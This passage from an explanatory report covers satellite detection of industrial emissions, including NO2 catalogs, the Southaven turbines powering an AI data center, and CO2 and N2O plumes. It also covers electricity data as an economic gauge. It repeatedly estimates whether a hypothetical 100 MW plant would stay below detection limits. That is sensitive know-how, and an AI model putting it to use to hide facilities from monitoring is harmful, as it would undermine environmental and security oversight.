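5 × 10,000 × 0.6 = 30,000 milligrams per second,

or 0.03 kg/s. The estimate then needs three corrections. Multiplying by about 1.38, the average ratio at the sources the group found, includes the NO that the satellite missed. A second factor, averaging 1.61, allows for the height of the plume. The standard TROPOMI data take the vertical distribution of NO2 from a coarse global model, which can't represent a single plume, whereas Beirle and colleagues place the added gas 500 metres above the ground. The third factor, 1.40 on average, replaces the NOx that decays before the air leaves the circle. Together they raise the estimate to 0.093 kg/s, or about 340 kg/h.

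Together, the corrections triple the raw result. Beirle, Borger and colleagues (2021) identified 451 sources in the group's first global list, *Catalog of NOx emissions from point sources*, but reported that their emission figures were generally too low, by a factor of about 2 and in extreme cases 8. The figures were low because that version corrected for the missing NO but not for plume height or decay. The later version corrects for these and for air flowing over mountains, which can produce false sources where the background pollution is high. Beirle and colleagues estimate the total error for a single source at 20 to 40% in most cases.

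### The catalog and its limits

The 2023 catalog uses TROPOMI data from May 2018 to November 2021. A program found the point with the highest value on the averaged map, tested whether it looked like a compact source, and erased the area around it. It repeated this 50,000 times and classified 2,475 of the points as compact sources. To enter the catalog, a source also had to exceed a minimum emission, have a statistical error below 30% and show up in at least six separate months. Most of the 1,139 sources that remained are near power plants.

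Beirle and colleagues compared each source with a list of fuel-burning power plants above 100 MW and a list of cities with more than 100,000 people. For 302 sources, neither list had an entry within 15 kilometres. They looked up a few of these and found cement works, mines, industrial areas and a plant that makes liquid fuel from coal. The ten strongest sources in the world all involve burning coal, and the strongest, a pair of power plants in South Africa, emits 2.76 kg/s, or nearly 10,000 kg/h.

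On average, the catalog's figures were within about 20% of official records from Germany and the United States. For six German sources away from large cities, they were 17% below the national register, with a correlation of 0.96. For 41 American sources, they were 22% below the records, but the correlation was only 0.64. Close averages can hide large errors at individual plants, a risk that shows more clearly in the American comparison than in the small German one.

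The minimum emission was 0.11 kg/s, or about 400 kg/h, over most land and 0.03 kg/s, or 108 kg/h, over bright desert, where skies are clear and the ground reflects more light up through the plume. The group had proposed these figures as detection limits in 2019 and kept them after inspecting examples on the new maps. They are too low to be limits for reliable detection. American records list another 38 power plants that emitted more than 0.11 kg/s but are missing from the catalog, almost as many as the 41 sources in the comparison. The program identified 36 of them as candidates but rejected them under its own rules.

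Many of those rejections keep false detections out of the catalog, and someone who already knows where a plant is can measure it without applying the same tests. Nearby sources cause a different problem. The German power plant Schwarze Pumpe was above the minimum too, but the program had already erased part of the map around a stronger plant 18 kilometres away. Near Riyadh, the program classified two large power plants as part of the city because they are less than 20 kilometres from its centre.

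### Gas turbines for a data center

TEMPO, a new NASA instrument, has made it possible to follow a single source from one fortnight to the next. It observes from geostationary orbit, where it stays above the same point on the equator, and measures NO2 over North America every daylight hour with pixels of about 2 by 4.5 kilometres.

*Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) used it to study Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis whose computers draw nearly 1 GW. Its owner, SpaceXAI, couldn't wait for a permanent power plant, so it brought in gas turbines on trailers and set them up 1.5 kilometres away in Southaven, Mississippi. The first arrived in August 2025, and a year later there were almost 70. Only 14 had selective catalytic reduction, which mixes ammonia into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst that turns NOx into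 nitrogen and water.

The researchers first compared April to July 2025 with the same months of 2026. The average NO2 column within 10 kilometres of the turbines rose by half, from 2.2 to 3.3 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre, or about 260 kilograms of extra NO2 in the air over that area. The highest reading moved from the city to the pixel just north of the turbines. The average wind was 15% weaker in 2026, far too small a change to explain the increase, and an older power plant adjacent to the turbines was emitting only about 20 kg/h.

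To estimate the turbines' emissions, the researchers rotated each hourly image so that the wind always blew in the same direction, then averaged the images over two weeks. Averaging cancels much of the noise, so plumes too faint to stand out in one image can become visible. They excluded cloudy images and those taken in winds below 3 metres per second. From each average they subtracted a similar average from before the turbines arrived, to remove the pollution from Memphis itself.

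They then calculated the flow of gas through imaginary lines across the plume:

emission = wind speed × NO2 along the line × 1.38

In a wind of 4 metres per second, a result of 489 kg/h corresponds to about 25 grams of NO2 per metre of plume length. Lines too close to the turbines give low results because much of the NO has not yet become NO2, and lines too far away give low results because NOx has decayed. Gauld and colleagues therefore averaged only the highest 20% of the results. Using the highest 10% or 30% instead changed the estimates for Colossus 2 by less than 1%.

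The researchers checked the TEMPO estimates against measurements from instruments in the stacks of seven American power plants. Across two-week periods from December 2024 to June 2026, the estimates had a correlation of 0.77 with the stack measurements but were too low by an average factor of 1.78. The researchers multiplied their results for Colossus 2 by this factor, which raised the average after February 2026 from 489 to 870 kg/h, with a standard error of 165. They first detected a plume in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kg/h, and by August 2026 the estimate had reached about 1,250.

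Mississippi has permitted 41 permanent turbines at the site, all with catalytic cleaning. At the permitted limits, they would emit 47 kg/h together. Gauld and colleagues estimated that the temporary fleet emitted about 19 times as much on average, and they report that their method could not have detected 47 kg/h. Satellite measurements could therefore show that this operator was running turbines without cleaning, but if the permitted turbines replace them, the same measurements should no longer detect the site, even though its electricity supply continues.

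### A fourfold disagreement

Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, calculated a much lower figure for the same turbines from equipment data. For each turbine, they multiplied capacity, running hours, assumed load, fuel use and NOx per unit of fuel. The estimated total for April to July 2026 was 216 kg/h, with a range of 162 to 269 kg/h depending on the turbines' load.

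Two checks support the lower estimate. Stack tests on two similar turbines in California gave 0.36 and 0.38 kilograms of NOx per megawatt-hour, almost exactly the rate that Qiang and colleagues assumed for that model. Combining such tests with the site's scheduled gas deliveries implies emissions of 181 to 309 kg/h from mid-July to September. Gauld and colleagues estimated 1,250 kg/h for August, which would require the turbines to emit at least four times as much NOx from the same gas as the tests suggest.

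That is possible, because no instrument measures these stacks continuously, and turbines that control NOx with water injection may perform worse in daily service than in a test. But the satellite estimate is also open to doubt, because the seven power plants used for calibration are in remote places with little other pollution, whereas Southaven borders a large city. Calibration can't explain the whole gap, though, because the satellite result was already more than twice the engineering estimate before correction. The dispute is unresolved, and any conversion between NOx and electricity at this site is uncertain by about a factor of four.

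The evidence that the turbines caused the increase is much stronger. Qiang and colleagues compared nitrogen dioxide within 5 kilometres of the turbines with levels 10 to 20 kilometres away, and matched each TEMPO scan to scans at the same hour and date in the two previous years. The difference grew by 1.10 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.58 to 1.66. The increase became larger as more turbines arrived, extended downwind and was largest in weak winds. TROPOMI data also showed a rise, which was the most unusual among 656 urban locations in the United States. A search that did not start from known sites also ranked Southaven at or near the top, and only a Colorado wildfire ever ranked above it in spring and early summer.

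The signal was stronger in light winds, because slow air spends longer over a source and picks up more gas. Winds below 3 metres per second accounted for 37% of the observations but about three quarters of the increase. Gauld and colleagues had discarded these hours because their method needs a reliable wind direction to line up the plumes.

The studies also differ on when the turbines became detectable. Gauld and colleagues found a plume in December 2025, four months after the first units arrived. Qiang and colleagues accumulated data month by month from February 2026 and found a significant increase only once they included May, when the fleet reached 1.5 GW. Their engineering estimate puts emissions before April at 120 kg/h at most, which is hard to reconcile with a December plume of 530 kg/h.

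### From kilograms to megawatts

To turn a NOx limit into a power limit, an analyst divides it by the NOx emitted per unit of electricity. Gauld and colleagues give 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 0.93 kilograms per megawatt-hour, for the turbines without catalytic cleaning. At that rate the catalog's minimum of 0.11 kg/s corresponds to

396 kg/h / 0.93 = about 430 MW,

and the desert minimum of 0.03 kg/s to about 120 MW. These are megawatts of installed capacity, because the researchers divided the emission by the capacity on site (933.5 MW on average) without knowing how much electricity it produced. Qiang and colleagues' figures imply that such turbines generated only about 37% of what they could have. If so, 430 MW of turbines would supply about 160 MW on average.

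| Source of the electricity | NOx (kg per MWh) | Kind of megawatt | MW at 0.11 kg/s | MW at 0.03 kg/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riyadh 9 power plant, burning oil and gas | 1.9 | installed | 200 | 55 |
| Southaven turbines without cleaning, satellite estimate | 0.93 | installed | 430 | 120 |
| The same turbines, engineering estimate | 0.46 | generated | 860 | 230 |
| Permitted turbines with cleaning | 0.038 | installed | 10,400 | 2,800 |

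The last row is the permitted 47 kg/h divided by the planned capacity of about 1,240 MW. With catalytic cleaning, it takes about 12 to 25 times as much generation to reach the minimum, depending on the estimate for uncleaned turbines. A 10 GW power station with this cleaning, larger than any gas-fired station today, would barely reach the catalog's lower limit over ordinary land.

Measurements at another data center support the same conclusion. The Abilene campus in Texas has ten turbines, all with catalytic cleaning, and stack tests of seven found emissions of only about 0.02 kilograms per megawatt-hour. Qiang and colleagues found no significant increase in NO2 there in the spring and early summer of 2026.

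The catalog limits apply to averages over more than three years. For a known site with four months of hourly TEMPO data, Qiang and colleagues calculate that emissions of about 101 kg/h would just reach statistical significance. A source of that strength would be missed about half the time. They give 150 kg/h as the rate at which a source would be detected 80% of the time. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95% detection would require about 190 kg/h.

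These thresholds depend on the engineering estimate of 216 kg/h, so they may not actually be lower than the catalog's. If the true emission was four times as high, the thresholds are too. Turbine capacity is a safer measure. The 19-in-20 threshold is nearly nine tenths of the signal from an average of 1,252 MW of uncleaned turbine capacity, or about 1.1 GW. Even at a known site on the edge of a city, a few months of data can reliably reveal only a very large fleet.

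Our imaginary 100 MW plant would emit far less than any of these limits. It burns 20 MW of gas, and at the same NOx per unit of fuel as the Southaven turbines without exhaust cleaning in the engineering estimate, it would emit about 3 kg/h, less than a hundredth of the catalog's general minimum and about a fortieth of its desert minimum. If the plant also generated its own 80 MW of electricity with such turbines, it would add 37 kg/h. Even ten times that rate would be just below the general minimum.

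### Sharper images of single plumes

Landsat and Sentinel-2 can also record NO2, although nobody designed them for it. Their pixels are 10 to 60 metres wide in the bands that matter. They can't separate the narrow absorption lines that TROPOMI uses, so Varon and colleagues compared each blue or violet image with others of the same place, taken when the wind carried the plume in a direction at least 60° different. Where the ground looks darker than in the comparison images, NO2 may have absorbed some of the light:

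extra NO2 along the light's path = −ln(brightness ratio) / σ

Here σ measures how strongly NO2 absorbs in that band. In several plumes, the extra NO2 reached about 0.002 moles, or 92 milligrams, above each square metre. That is around 60 times the ordinary column over Memphis, yet it dims the violet light by less than 9%. A slightly wet field or a change in the angle of the sun can have a similar effect, so the method depends on good comparison images.

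Landsat 8 and Sentinel-2 images can separate neighbouring sources. Qurayyah I and II, two Saudi gas-fired plants of nearly 4 GW each, stand less than 3 kilometres apart and merge into one source in TROPOMI data. Landsat 8 recorded a plume from each on the same morning in October 2021, and Varon and colleagues estimated emissions of 1,930 kg/h for one and 1,470 kg/h for the other. At the Riyadh 9 plant, Sentinel-2 distinguished the plumes of individual stacks. Across five power plants, the estimates differed from earlier ones by about 30% on average.

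Varon and colleagues infer a detection limit of about 500 kg/h over bright, uniform ground, equivalent to the emissions from about 540 MW of installed turbines at Gauld and colleagues' rate. This limit is also optimistic for reliable detection. Riyadh 9, which stands in the desert, emitted about 3,500 kg/h on average, seven times the limit, yet a clear plume appeared in only 76% of usable Landsat 8 passes. Plumes were detected far less often over darker ground. At the Jim Bridger coal plant in Wyoming, which has burners designed to limit NOx, only one of 11 clear passes in 2020 showed a plume. On the day of that detection, the wind was very light and the plant's own instruments recorded 800 kg/h.

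The sharper images therefore give little help in finding weak sources. They are more useful for identifying which of several plants produced a plume that TROPOMI has already detected, and for studying past emissions, because Landsat has had a blue band since 1982.

### Nitrogen dioxide as a gauge of output

Factories, lorries and power stations burn more fuel when business is good, so NO2 might also serve as an early measure of economic output. Economists at the World Bank and the Banque de France have tried it, and Morris and Zhang have used it to check China's official figures. Unlike night-light readings, NO2 readings capture activity during the working day and do not pick up street lamps.

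For small changes, the link has three parts:

growth in NOx ≈ growth in output + growth in fuel burned per unit of output + growth in NOx per unit of fuel

Economists want to measure output, but NOx emissions also depend on how much fuel industry burns per unit of output and how much NOx it emits per unit of fuel. If output grows by 5% while industry uses 2% less fuel per unit of output and new filters and burners cut NOx per unit of fuel by 10%, NOx falls by about 7%. Anyone who took this for a 7% fall in output would be wrong by 12 percentage points. Analysts usually try to avoid this error by assuming that technology changes slowly and looking only at changes over weeks or months, but a new emission rule can take effect within a year.

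The measure works best when activity changes abruptly while the equipment stays the same. The Navajo coal plant in Arizona was one of the largest American sources until it closed at the end of 2019. Beirle and colleagues' annual emission estimates for it dropped to nearly zero in 2020 and 2021. At two neighbouring lignite plants in Germany, Niederaussem and Neurath, their estimates fell from 1.2 kg/s in 2018 to 0.7 kg/s in 2019 and 0.5 kg/s in 2020, and the official register shows a similar reduction.

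The lockdowns of 2020 caused sudden changes on a much larger scale. *Nitrogen dioxide decline and rebound observed by GOME-2 and TROPOMI* used a morning instrument and an afternoon one to track the fall and recovery in NO2. These changes are hard to interpret as a measure of industrial output because people stopped driving at the same time as factories closed. Traffic is also a large source of NOx, so a city's NO2 could fall steeply even if all its factories kept running.

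Slower changes are even harder to interpret. From 2009 to 2021 Varon and colleagues measured 132 plumes from Riyadh 9. Saudi Arabia introduced new air quality standards in 2012, yet the plant's average emissions were a third higher afterwards, and may then have declined slightly. They suggest that the plant may have generated more electricity to make up for less elsewhere, and that better pollution controls may explain the later decline, but they could not separate these effects without a record of the plant's output. Emissions were also at least 1.9 times as high in summer as in winter, probably because of air conditioning, so an analyst would have to compare the same months in different years.

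Southaven shows how much equipment can affect emissions. By the engineering estimate, turbines without catalytic cleaning produced 78% of the electricity and 98% of the NOx. If the operator fitted catalytic cleaning to these turbines, emissions would fall by nearly nine tenths, and satellites would record a drop almost as large as a shutdown would cause, even though the data center used as much power as before. Emissions per megawatt-hour may rise first, because state authorisation for all the cleaned turbines is due to expire at the end of 2026. The average for the turbines still allowed to run would then be about 16% higher.

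As with night lights, a change in the data can look like a change in output. When TROPOMI's operators reprocessed its data with newer software, the measured NO2 columns rose by about 10 to 40%, so a series that mixed the two versions would show a false increase. The catalog also leaves out readings taken when the sun is more than 65° from the vertical, which removes part of the winter north of about 40° latitude, including at least several weeks in Germany.

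Even a perfect record of NOx would cover only industry that burns fuel. When a factory runs on purchased electricity, the emissions occur at a power station, perhaps hundreds of kilometres away, where they mix with those from supplying every other customer. An aluminium smelter powered by a hydroelectric dam adds almost no NO2 anywhere, however much metal it makes.

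## Gases that show what a plant makes

Nitrogen dioxide is evidence that fuel is burning, but power stations, cement kilns and steelworks all emit it. Other gases come from the reactions of particular industries, so identifying them helps an analyst work out what a plant makes.

### Reactions and their gases

Carbon dioxide (CO2) is the least specific of these gases. Every carbon fuel produces it when burned, and so does limestone when a kiln turns it into lime or cement. Heating 100 tonnes of pure limestone leaves 56 tonnes of lime and releases 44 tonnes of CO2, which a satellite cannot distinguish from the CO2 produced by the kiln's flame. The air above each square metre of ground already holds more than 6 kilograms of CO2, so a plume adds little to the total.

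Sulfur dioxide (SO2) comes from coal, oil and metal ores that contain sulfur. Chalcopyrite, the most common copper ore, contains about as much sulfur as copper by weight, so smelting a tonne of copper from it produces about two tonnes of SO2. NASA's *Combined Catalogue of Sulfur Dioxide Emissions* lists 759 continuous sources from 2005 to 2021, of which 477 are power plants, 74 are smelters and 106 are volcanoes. With TROPOMI data, the catalog includes sources as weak as 8,000 tonnes a year. A smelter that released all its SO2 would emit that much by making 4,000 tonnes of copper a year, but one that turned 99% of the gas into sulfuric acid would need to make about 400,000 tonnes.

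Exhaust cleaning also makes SO2 a less reliable measure of output. Global emissions in the catalog fell by about half over the period, although the world burned more coal at the end than at the start. *Improving global SO2 emission inventories using Sentinel-5P TROPOMI satellite data* describes a fully automatic search based on wind and gradients, like the one for NOx. The search found 130 industrial sites, most of them close to power plants already on a public list.

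Carbon monoxide (CO) is a better sign of steelmaking. In a blast furnace, hot coke and air form CO, which strips the oxygen from iron ore. Steelworks burn most of the leftover gas as fuel, but enough escapes for TROPOMI to measure. *Comparing space-based to reported carbon monoxide emission estimates* (Leguijt, Maasakkers and colleagues, 2025) estimated the 2019 emissions of 21 European steelworks. The estimates confirmed what most of the plants had reported, according to *Annual carbon monoxide emissions measured from Europe's 21 largest steel plants*, a summary by the Dutch space research institute SRON.

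In a conference abstract with the same title, Leguijt, Maasakkers and colleagues (2024) discuss two plants whose reported figures for 2019 disagreed with the satellite estimates. The satellite estimates for 2020 were similar to those for 2019, but the plants' reported figures for 2020 matched them. This suggests that the 2019 reports were wrong.

CO is harder to use for plants without good records. *Global CO Emission Estimation for Steel Plants Using TROPOMI Data* (Bronstring, 2025) applied automatic plume detection to 180 steel plants over six years. The existing software had an average bias of 3.41 kg/s, or about 12 tonnes an hour, against the European emissions register. Neural networks found up to 136% more plumes, and the best one reduced the bias to 1.20 kg/s. Part of the bias may arise because weak emissions often leave no visible plume, so an average over detected plumes mostly counts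 days with high emissions.

### Picking out a gas by its absorption

Imaging spectrometers have much smaller pixels than TROPOMI and record reflected sunlight at hundreds of wavelengths in each pixel. *The Carbon Mapper emissions monitoring system* (Duren, Cusworth and colleagues, 2025) describes Tanager-1, which the company Planet launched in August 2024. The non-profit Carbon Mapper uses the satellite's data to publish emissions from individual sites. Tanager-1 has 30-metre pixels and records wavelengths from 0.4 to 2.5 micrometres in steps of 5 nanometres. It can cover up to 250,000 square kilometres a day, so imaging all the world's land once would take about 20 months, even without clouds.

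EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station since 2022, covers the same wavelengths in steps of 7 nanometres, with 60-metre pixels. It was originally built to map minerals in deserts. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning on hyperspectral radiance* (2026) shows the effect of pixel size. An aircraft recorded five methane plumes with 30-centimetre pixels, but only three were still visible after the researchers averaged the data to EMIT's resolution. Their software found two of those three in EMIT's image.

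Each gas absorbs sunlight at its own set of wavelengths. A matched filter searches for that pattern and estimates the amount of extra gas α in each pixel:

α = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ t / (tᵀ Σ⁻¹ t)

Here x is the pixel's spectrum, a list with one reading for each wavelength, and μ is the average spectrum of the background. The change that one unit of gas would cause at each wavelength is t, calculated from laboratory measurements. The matrix Σ describes how readings at different wavelengths normally vary together across the image, and its inverse gives that variation little weight.

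Suppose one unit of gas lowers the readings at three wavelengths by 0, 1 and 2. If a pixel's readings are 0, 2 and 4 below average, the formula gives two units of gas. A dark roof with no gas above it might lower all three readings by 3, and a filter without Σ would give 1.8 units. But if brightness across the image varies at all three wavelengths together with a standard deviation of 10, and the independent noise at each wavelength has a standard deviation of 1, the full formula gives only 0.015 units for the roof.

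The filter works less well on surfaces that absorb at nearly the same wavelengths as the gas. Bue, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation* that false signals as strong as real plumes fill 1 to 5% of a typical methane image. Even in flights over known methane sources, real plumes covered less than 1% of the pixels.

Once software has outlined a plume, it can add up the mass of extra gas inside and calculate the emission rate:

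emission = mass × wind speed / plume length

A source's emission rate is roughly the mass of extra gas in its plume divided by the time the gas takes to cross the plume, which is about the plume's length divided by the wind speed. Suppose a plume of nitrous oxide (N2O) covers 100 Tanager-1 pixels of 900 square metres each, with an average of 2.2 grams of extra gas per square metre, or 198 kilograms in total. If the plume is 1 kilometre long and the wind blows at 3 metres per second, the gas takes 333 seconds to cross it, so the source emits about 0.59 kg/s, or 2.1 tonnes an hour. If the assumed wind speed is 20% too high, the emission estimate will also be 20% too high.

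### Nylon and fertilizer

N2O is a strong clue to what a plant makes, because few industrial processes release it in large amounts. One of them is the production of adipic acid, a raw material for nylon, which yields about 0.3 tonnes of N2O per tonne of acid. The world has fewer than 50 adipic acid plants. *Satellite observations of nitrous oxide emissions from adipic acid production* (Balasus and Cusworth, 2026) reports Tanager-1 measurements of three plants in China, checked against EMIT. Earlier, in February 2026, *Mapping ammonia emission plumes using shortwave infrared imaging spectroscopy* (Balasus, Cusworth and colleagues, 2026) reported measurements from the same satellite of ammonia from fertilizer production in Pakistan and Uzbekistan.

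| Site | Gas | Tanager-1 estimate (tonnes per hour) | Other satellite estimates (tonnes per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiyuan, China | N2O | 2.15 | 1.93, average of nine days |
| Dezhou, China | N2O | 19.6 | 19.2, average of four days |
| Chongqing, China | N2O | 55.6 | 59.9, one day in 2024 |
| Fertilizer plant, Pakistan | ammonia | 0.84 | 3.2 to 8.0, from 2013–2017 |
| Fertilizer production, Uzbekistan | ammonia | 1.69, from two sources | 2.7, from 2008–2016 |

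If the N2O rates held all year, the three Chinese plants would emit 0.68 million tonnes, more than twice what recent inventories estimate for adipic acid production worldwide. The agreement with EMIT makes it less likely that Tanager-1 happened to pass on unusual days. But the estimates from the two instruments rely on the same method and the same weather model for the wind, so they may share errors. Tests with known releases of methane support the method, but nobody has done such a test with N2O.

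Dividing the N2O emissions by 0.3 gives a minimum for the plant's output. At a steady rate, Chongqing would be making at least 1.6 million tonnes of adipic acid a year (1.0 to 2.2 million, given the uncertainty in the emissions). The minimum for Taiyuan is 63,000 tonnes. Equipment that destroys more than 90% of the N2O has existed since the 1990s, and a plant using it could make over ten times as much acid for the same emissions.

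The same problem affects changes over time. Tanager-1 detected two N2O sources in the city of Pingdingshan in July 2025 and April 2026, only the southern one in June 2026, and only the northern one that September. Either production or gas treatment may have changed, so Balasus and Cusworth left these sources out of their total.

The ammonia estimates are less consistent. For the plant in Pakistan, estimates from older satellites with coarse pixels were four to ten times as high as those from Tanager-1. Emissions may have fallen in the meantime, or the older estimates may have included nearby sources or assumed the wrong lifetime for ammonia in the air. Ammonia is the plant's product, so emissions may depend more on leaks than on output.

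Balasus and colleagues repeated the analysis in three separate wavelength ranges to check that another gas had not produced the signal, and the plumes appeared in all three. Neither study measured the method's false alarm rate, and the N2O study began with a list of known factories.

### Automatic searches and false plumes

Růžička, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection*, searched EMIT images without choosing the plants beforehand. Their software uses a neural network to find plume shapes in the matched filter's output. It then divides the spectra inside each suspected plume by spectra of similar ground outside it, and checks whether the remaining absorption matches that of the gas.

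Automated detection works well for large methane plumes. From January to March 2026, one system processed 7,976 images and raised 46 alerts, of which analysts judged 43 correct, one incorrect and two uncertain. At the same strict setting, it made 646 detections in about 46,000 images from 2024 and 2025, including 157 real plumes that human reviewers had missed. Reviewers had rejected or could not confirm another 115, so up to 18% of the detections may have been false. This setting had produced no false alarms in an earlier test on 3,175 images.

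Other gases are harder to detect because their absorption is weaker or less distinctive. The researchers searched more than 7,200 images of places likely to emit methane, then searched other images of any site where they found a plume. They recorded 219 plumes of nitrogen dioxide from power plants, 78 of ammonia, mostly from ammonia and fertilizer plants, and 51 of CO, mostly from steelworks. True and false detections overlapped too much for the system to work without human checks.

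Some false detections came from the ground. Limestone quarries can look like CO plumes because limestone, like CO, absorbs near 2.3 micrometres. Certain minerals can be mistaken for ammonia or nitrogen dioxide, and algae in rivers may also explain some false nitrogen dioxide plumes. In 13 images, an ammonia plume coincided with a methane plume. Růžička and colleagues discarded five of the 13 after removing the wavelengths where both gases absorb.

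Reviewers also use what they can see on the ground to reject false plumes. Carbon Mapper publishes a plume only if analysts can connect it to a credible source. NASA's reviewers are likely to reject a signal over wilderness with no visible infrastructure, although new construction or a leaking pipeline occasionally produces a real plume there. These rules could also exclude a real plume emitted by an unknown plant.

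### Carbon dioxide limits in megawatts

Tanager-1's calculated CO2 limit is about 10 tonnes an hour in its most sensitive mode and 19 in its standard mode. These figures assume a wind of 3 metres per second, the sun 45° from the vertical and ground that reflects 25% of the light. The calculation is roughly

limit = 2 × noise × pixel width × wind speed.

In the sensitive mode, the noise in one pixel is about 14 grams of CO2 per square metre. This gives a limit of 2 × 14 × 30 × 3 = 2,520 grams per second, or 9 tonnes an hour, which is close to the published figure. The limit doubles if the wind speed doubles.

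The 2 means the signal in one pixel must reach two standard deviations of the noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution, about 2% of empty pixels will exceed this by chance, or some 9,000 in an image 19 kilometres square. Analysts therefore need several neighbouring pixels above this threshold, in the shape of a plume. The designers aimed to detect 90% of sources emitting at least 100 tonnes an hour. That is a more realistic figure for reliable detection, though Duren and colleagues had not yet confirmed it with tests.

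We can convert these limits into power using 2023 averages from the US Energy Information Administration's *How much carbon dioxide is produced per kilowatthour of U.S. electricity generation?*. American coal plants emitted an average of 1.05 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour of electricity, and gas plants emitted 0.435 tonnes.

| CO2 (tonnes per hour) | Basis | Coal power (MW of electricity) | Gas power (MW of electricity) |
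|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Tanager-1, calculated, most sensitive mode | 10 | 23 |
| 19 | Tanager-1, calculated, standard mode | 18 | 44 |
| 100 | Tanager-1, goal for 90% detection | 95 | 230 |
| 1,600 | satellites with pixels kilometres wide | 1,500 | 3,700 |

By August 2025, Tanager-1 had recorded about 1,200 CO2 plumes. TerraDaily reports that an early one, from the Kendal coal plant in South Africa, was 3 kilometres long, with estimated emissions of 600 tonnes an hour. At the average emission rate of American coal plants, that corresponds to about 570 MW, a seventh of Kendal's capacity. Without the plant's records for that day, it is unclear whether most of the plant was idle or the estimate was too low.

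Satellites do not always detect a plume, even from large plants. Cusworth (2023) reports that PRISMA, an older Italian imaging spectrometer, recorded CO2 plumes in only half of its images of more than 30 coal plants. Tanager-1 is more sensitive, but one image without a plume is still weak evidence that a plant is off.

Our imaginary 100 MW plant emits about 4 tonnes of CO2 an hour from its gas burner, which is below every limit in the table. If it also burned gas to generate its 80 MW of electricity, the total would be about 39 tonnes an hour. An analyst who knew the location might then detect a plume under good conditions, but could not rely on doing so.

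Catalytic cleaning reduces NOx emissions but not CO2 emissions, so a gas-fired station generating 1 GW emits about 435 tonnes of CO2 an hour with or without it. Tanager-1 should therefore be able to detect a fleet like the one permitted at Southaven from its CO2, even if its NOx emissions are too low to measure.

### Electric plants without a process gas

Some plants that run on electricity still release gas from their process. Aluminium smelters use carbon electrodes, which combine with oxygen from the ore to form at least 1.2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of metal. At about 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, the 950 MW Tomago smelter would make 68 tonnes of aluminium and at least 83 tonnes of CO2 an hour. This CO2 rate is close to Tanager-1's detection goal, though the gas may be harder to detect if it leaves through many vents.

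Data centers, machine shops and uranium enrichment plants have no comparable emissions. Computers and electric motors release no gas in normal use, and an enrichment plant keeps its uranium gas in sealed pipes. If one of these sites buys its electricity, the only large gas plume connected with it is at a power station, which may be far away.

If our plant bought its 80 MW from a coal station generating 2,000 MW, the plant would account for 84 of the station's 2,100 tonnes of CO2 an hour. That is 4%, well below the uncertainty of about 35% in Tanager-1's emission estimate for Chongqing. On a real grid, many stations would share the extra load, so the change at each would be even smaller.

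## Electricity statistics and unrecorded loads

A plant that buys its electricity may release no measurable emissions on site, but that electricity still has to be generated. Grid operators record generation hourly, and suppliers meter most of their customers' consumption. Economists use the totals to estimate economic growth, while utilities and intelligence agencies have used gaps in the records to look for unrecorded consumers.

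### Why electricity follows output

Almost every business uses electricity, and few can replace it at short notice. Because it is expensive to store, grid operators have to match generation to demand from second to second, which gives them quick and fairly accurate records. Kaufmann and Kaliberda (1996), in *Integrating the Unofficial Economy into the Dynamics of Post-Socialist Economies*, treat electricity use as the best physical indicator of overall economic activity. Its elasticity with respect to GDP is usually close to one, so 1% more output goes with about 1% more electricity. By the estimates they cite, a 10% price rise cuts electricity use by only 0.5 to 1.5% in the short term.

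Over several years the link drifts. For small changes,

growth in electricity use ≈ growth in output + growth in electricity used per unit of output.

The last term falls when factories install more efficient motors and rises when households switch from coal stoves to electric heaters. A cold winter raises it for a few months. Rooftop solar panels lower the load on the grid even if their owners use as much electricity as before.

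The mix of industries is often the main reason that electricity use and output grow at different rates. Suppose that heavy industry makes 20% of a country's output but uses 60% of its electricity. In a good year heavy industry grows by 10% and everything else by 8%, so output grows by 8.4% and electricity use by 9.2%. The next year heavy industry doesn't grow, while the rest again grows by 8%. Output growth falls to 6.4%, but growth in electricity use falls to 3.2%. An analyst who expected the two to move together would suspect that the government had exaggerated its GDP, even though every figure was correct.

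*Mission Implausible III* (Hanousek and Palda, 2004) reports that Czech iron and steel production fell from 21 million tonnes in 1990 to 6 million in 1997. Czech energy use per unit of GDP fell by about 30% between 1989 and 1998, while in the European Union it hardly changed. At the same time, Czech households were replacing coal stoves with gas and electric heating and buying more appliances, which raised their electricity use without raising recorded output.

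### Grid load in the pandemic

These drifts are slow, so electricity is most useful for measuring sudden shocks. In *Early Economic Impacts of COVID-19 in Europe*, Cicala (2020) combined hourly electricity use by country from 2016 onwards with weather station readings to remove the effect of heating and cooling. In the week ending 4 April 2020, electricity use in the European Union was down roughly 10%. The paper is dated 8 April, weeks before the first official GDP figures for that spring.

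In simplified form, the weather correction subtracts the change in demand that the temperature difference would normally cause. Suppose a country uses 12% less electricity than in the same week a year earlier, but the week is also 2 °C warmer. If each degree of warmth normally cuts demand by 1%, the correction attributes 2 of the 12 percentage points to the weather and the other 10 to the shock.

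A 10% fall in electricity use does not imply a 10% fall in GDP. People who stay at home use more power there, and a closed restaurant may leave its freezers on. Fezzi and Fanghella (2020), in *Tracking GDP in real-time using electricity market data*, estimated the loss of GDP in twelve European countries during the first wave of the pandemic. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the official figures for the first two quarters of 2020. They also ran placebo tests, which apply the same calculation to periods without a pandemic and should find no loss. They estimated that activity in most European countries had returned to its earlier level by August 2020.

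Economics Observatory describes an extension of this work to about 15 European countries. It uses daily electricity data for each country, with fixed effects like those in the night-light regressions. The method needs only electricity and temperature data. Fezzi told the University of Exeter that these data are public for virtually all developed economies. Fezzi also warned that the estimates measure the whole effect of the pandemic and cannot isolate the effect of lockdowns, since GDP also fell in Sweden, which had no lockdown.

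The agreement with official figures is impressive, but 2020 was an easy test because the shock was so large. In an ordinary quarter GDP might grow by 0.5%, and a 1% error in the weather correction would be twice as large as that growth.

### The dispute over Chinese growth

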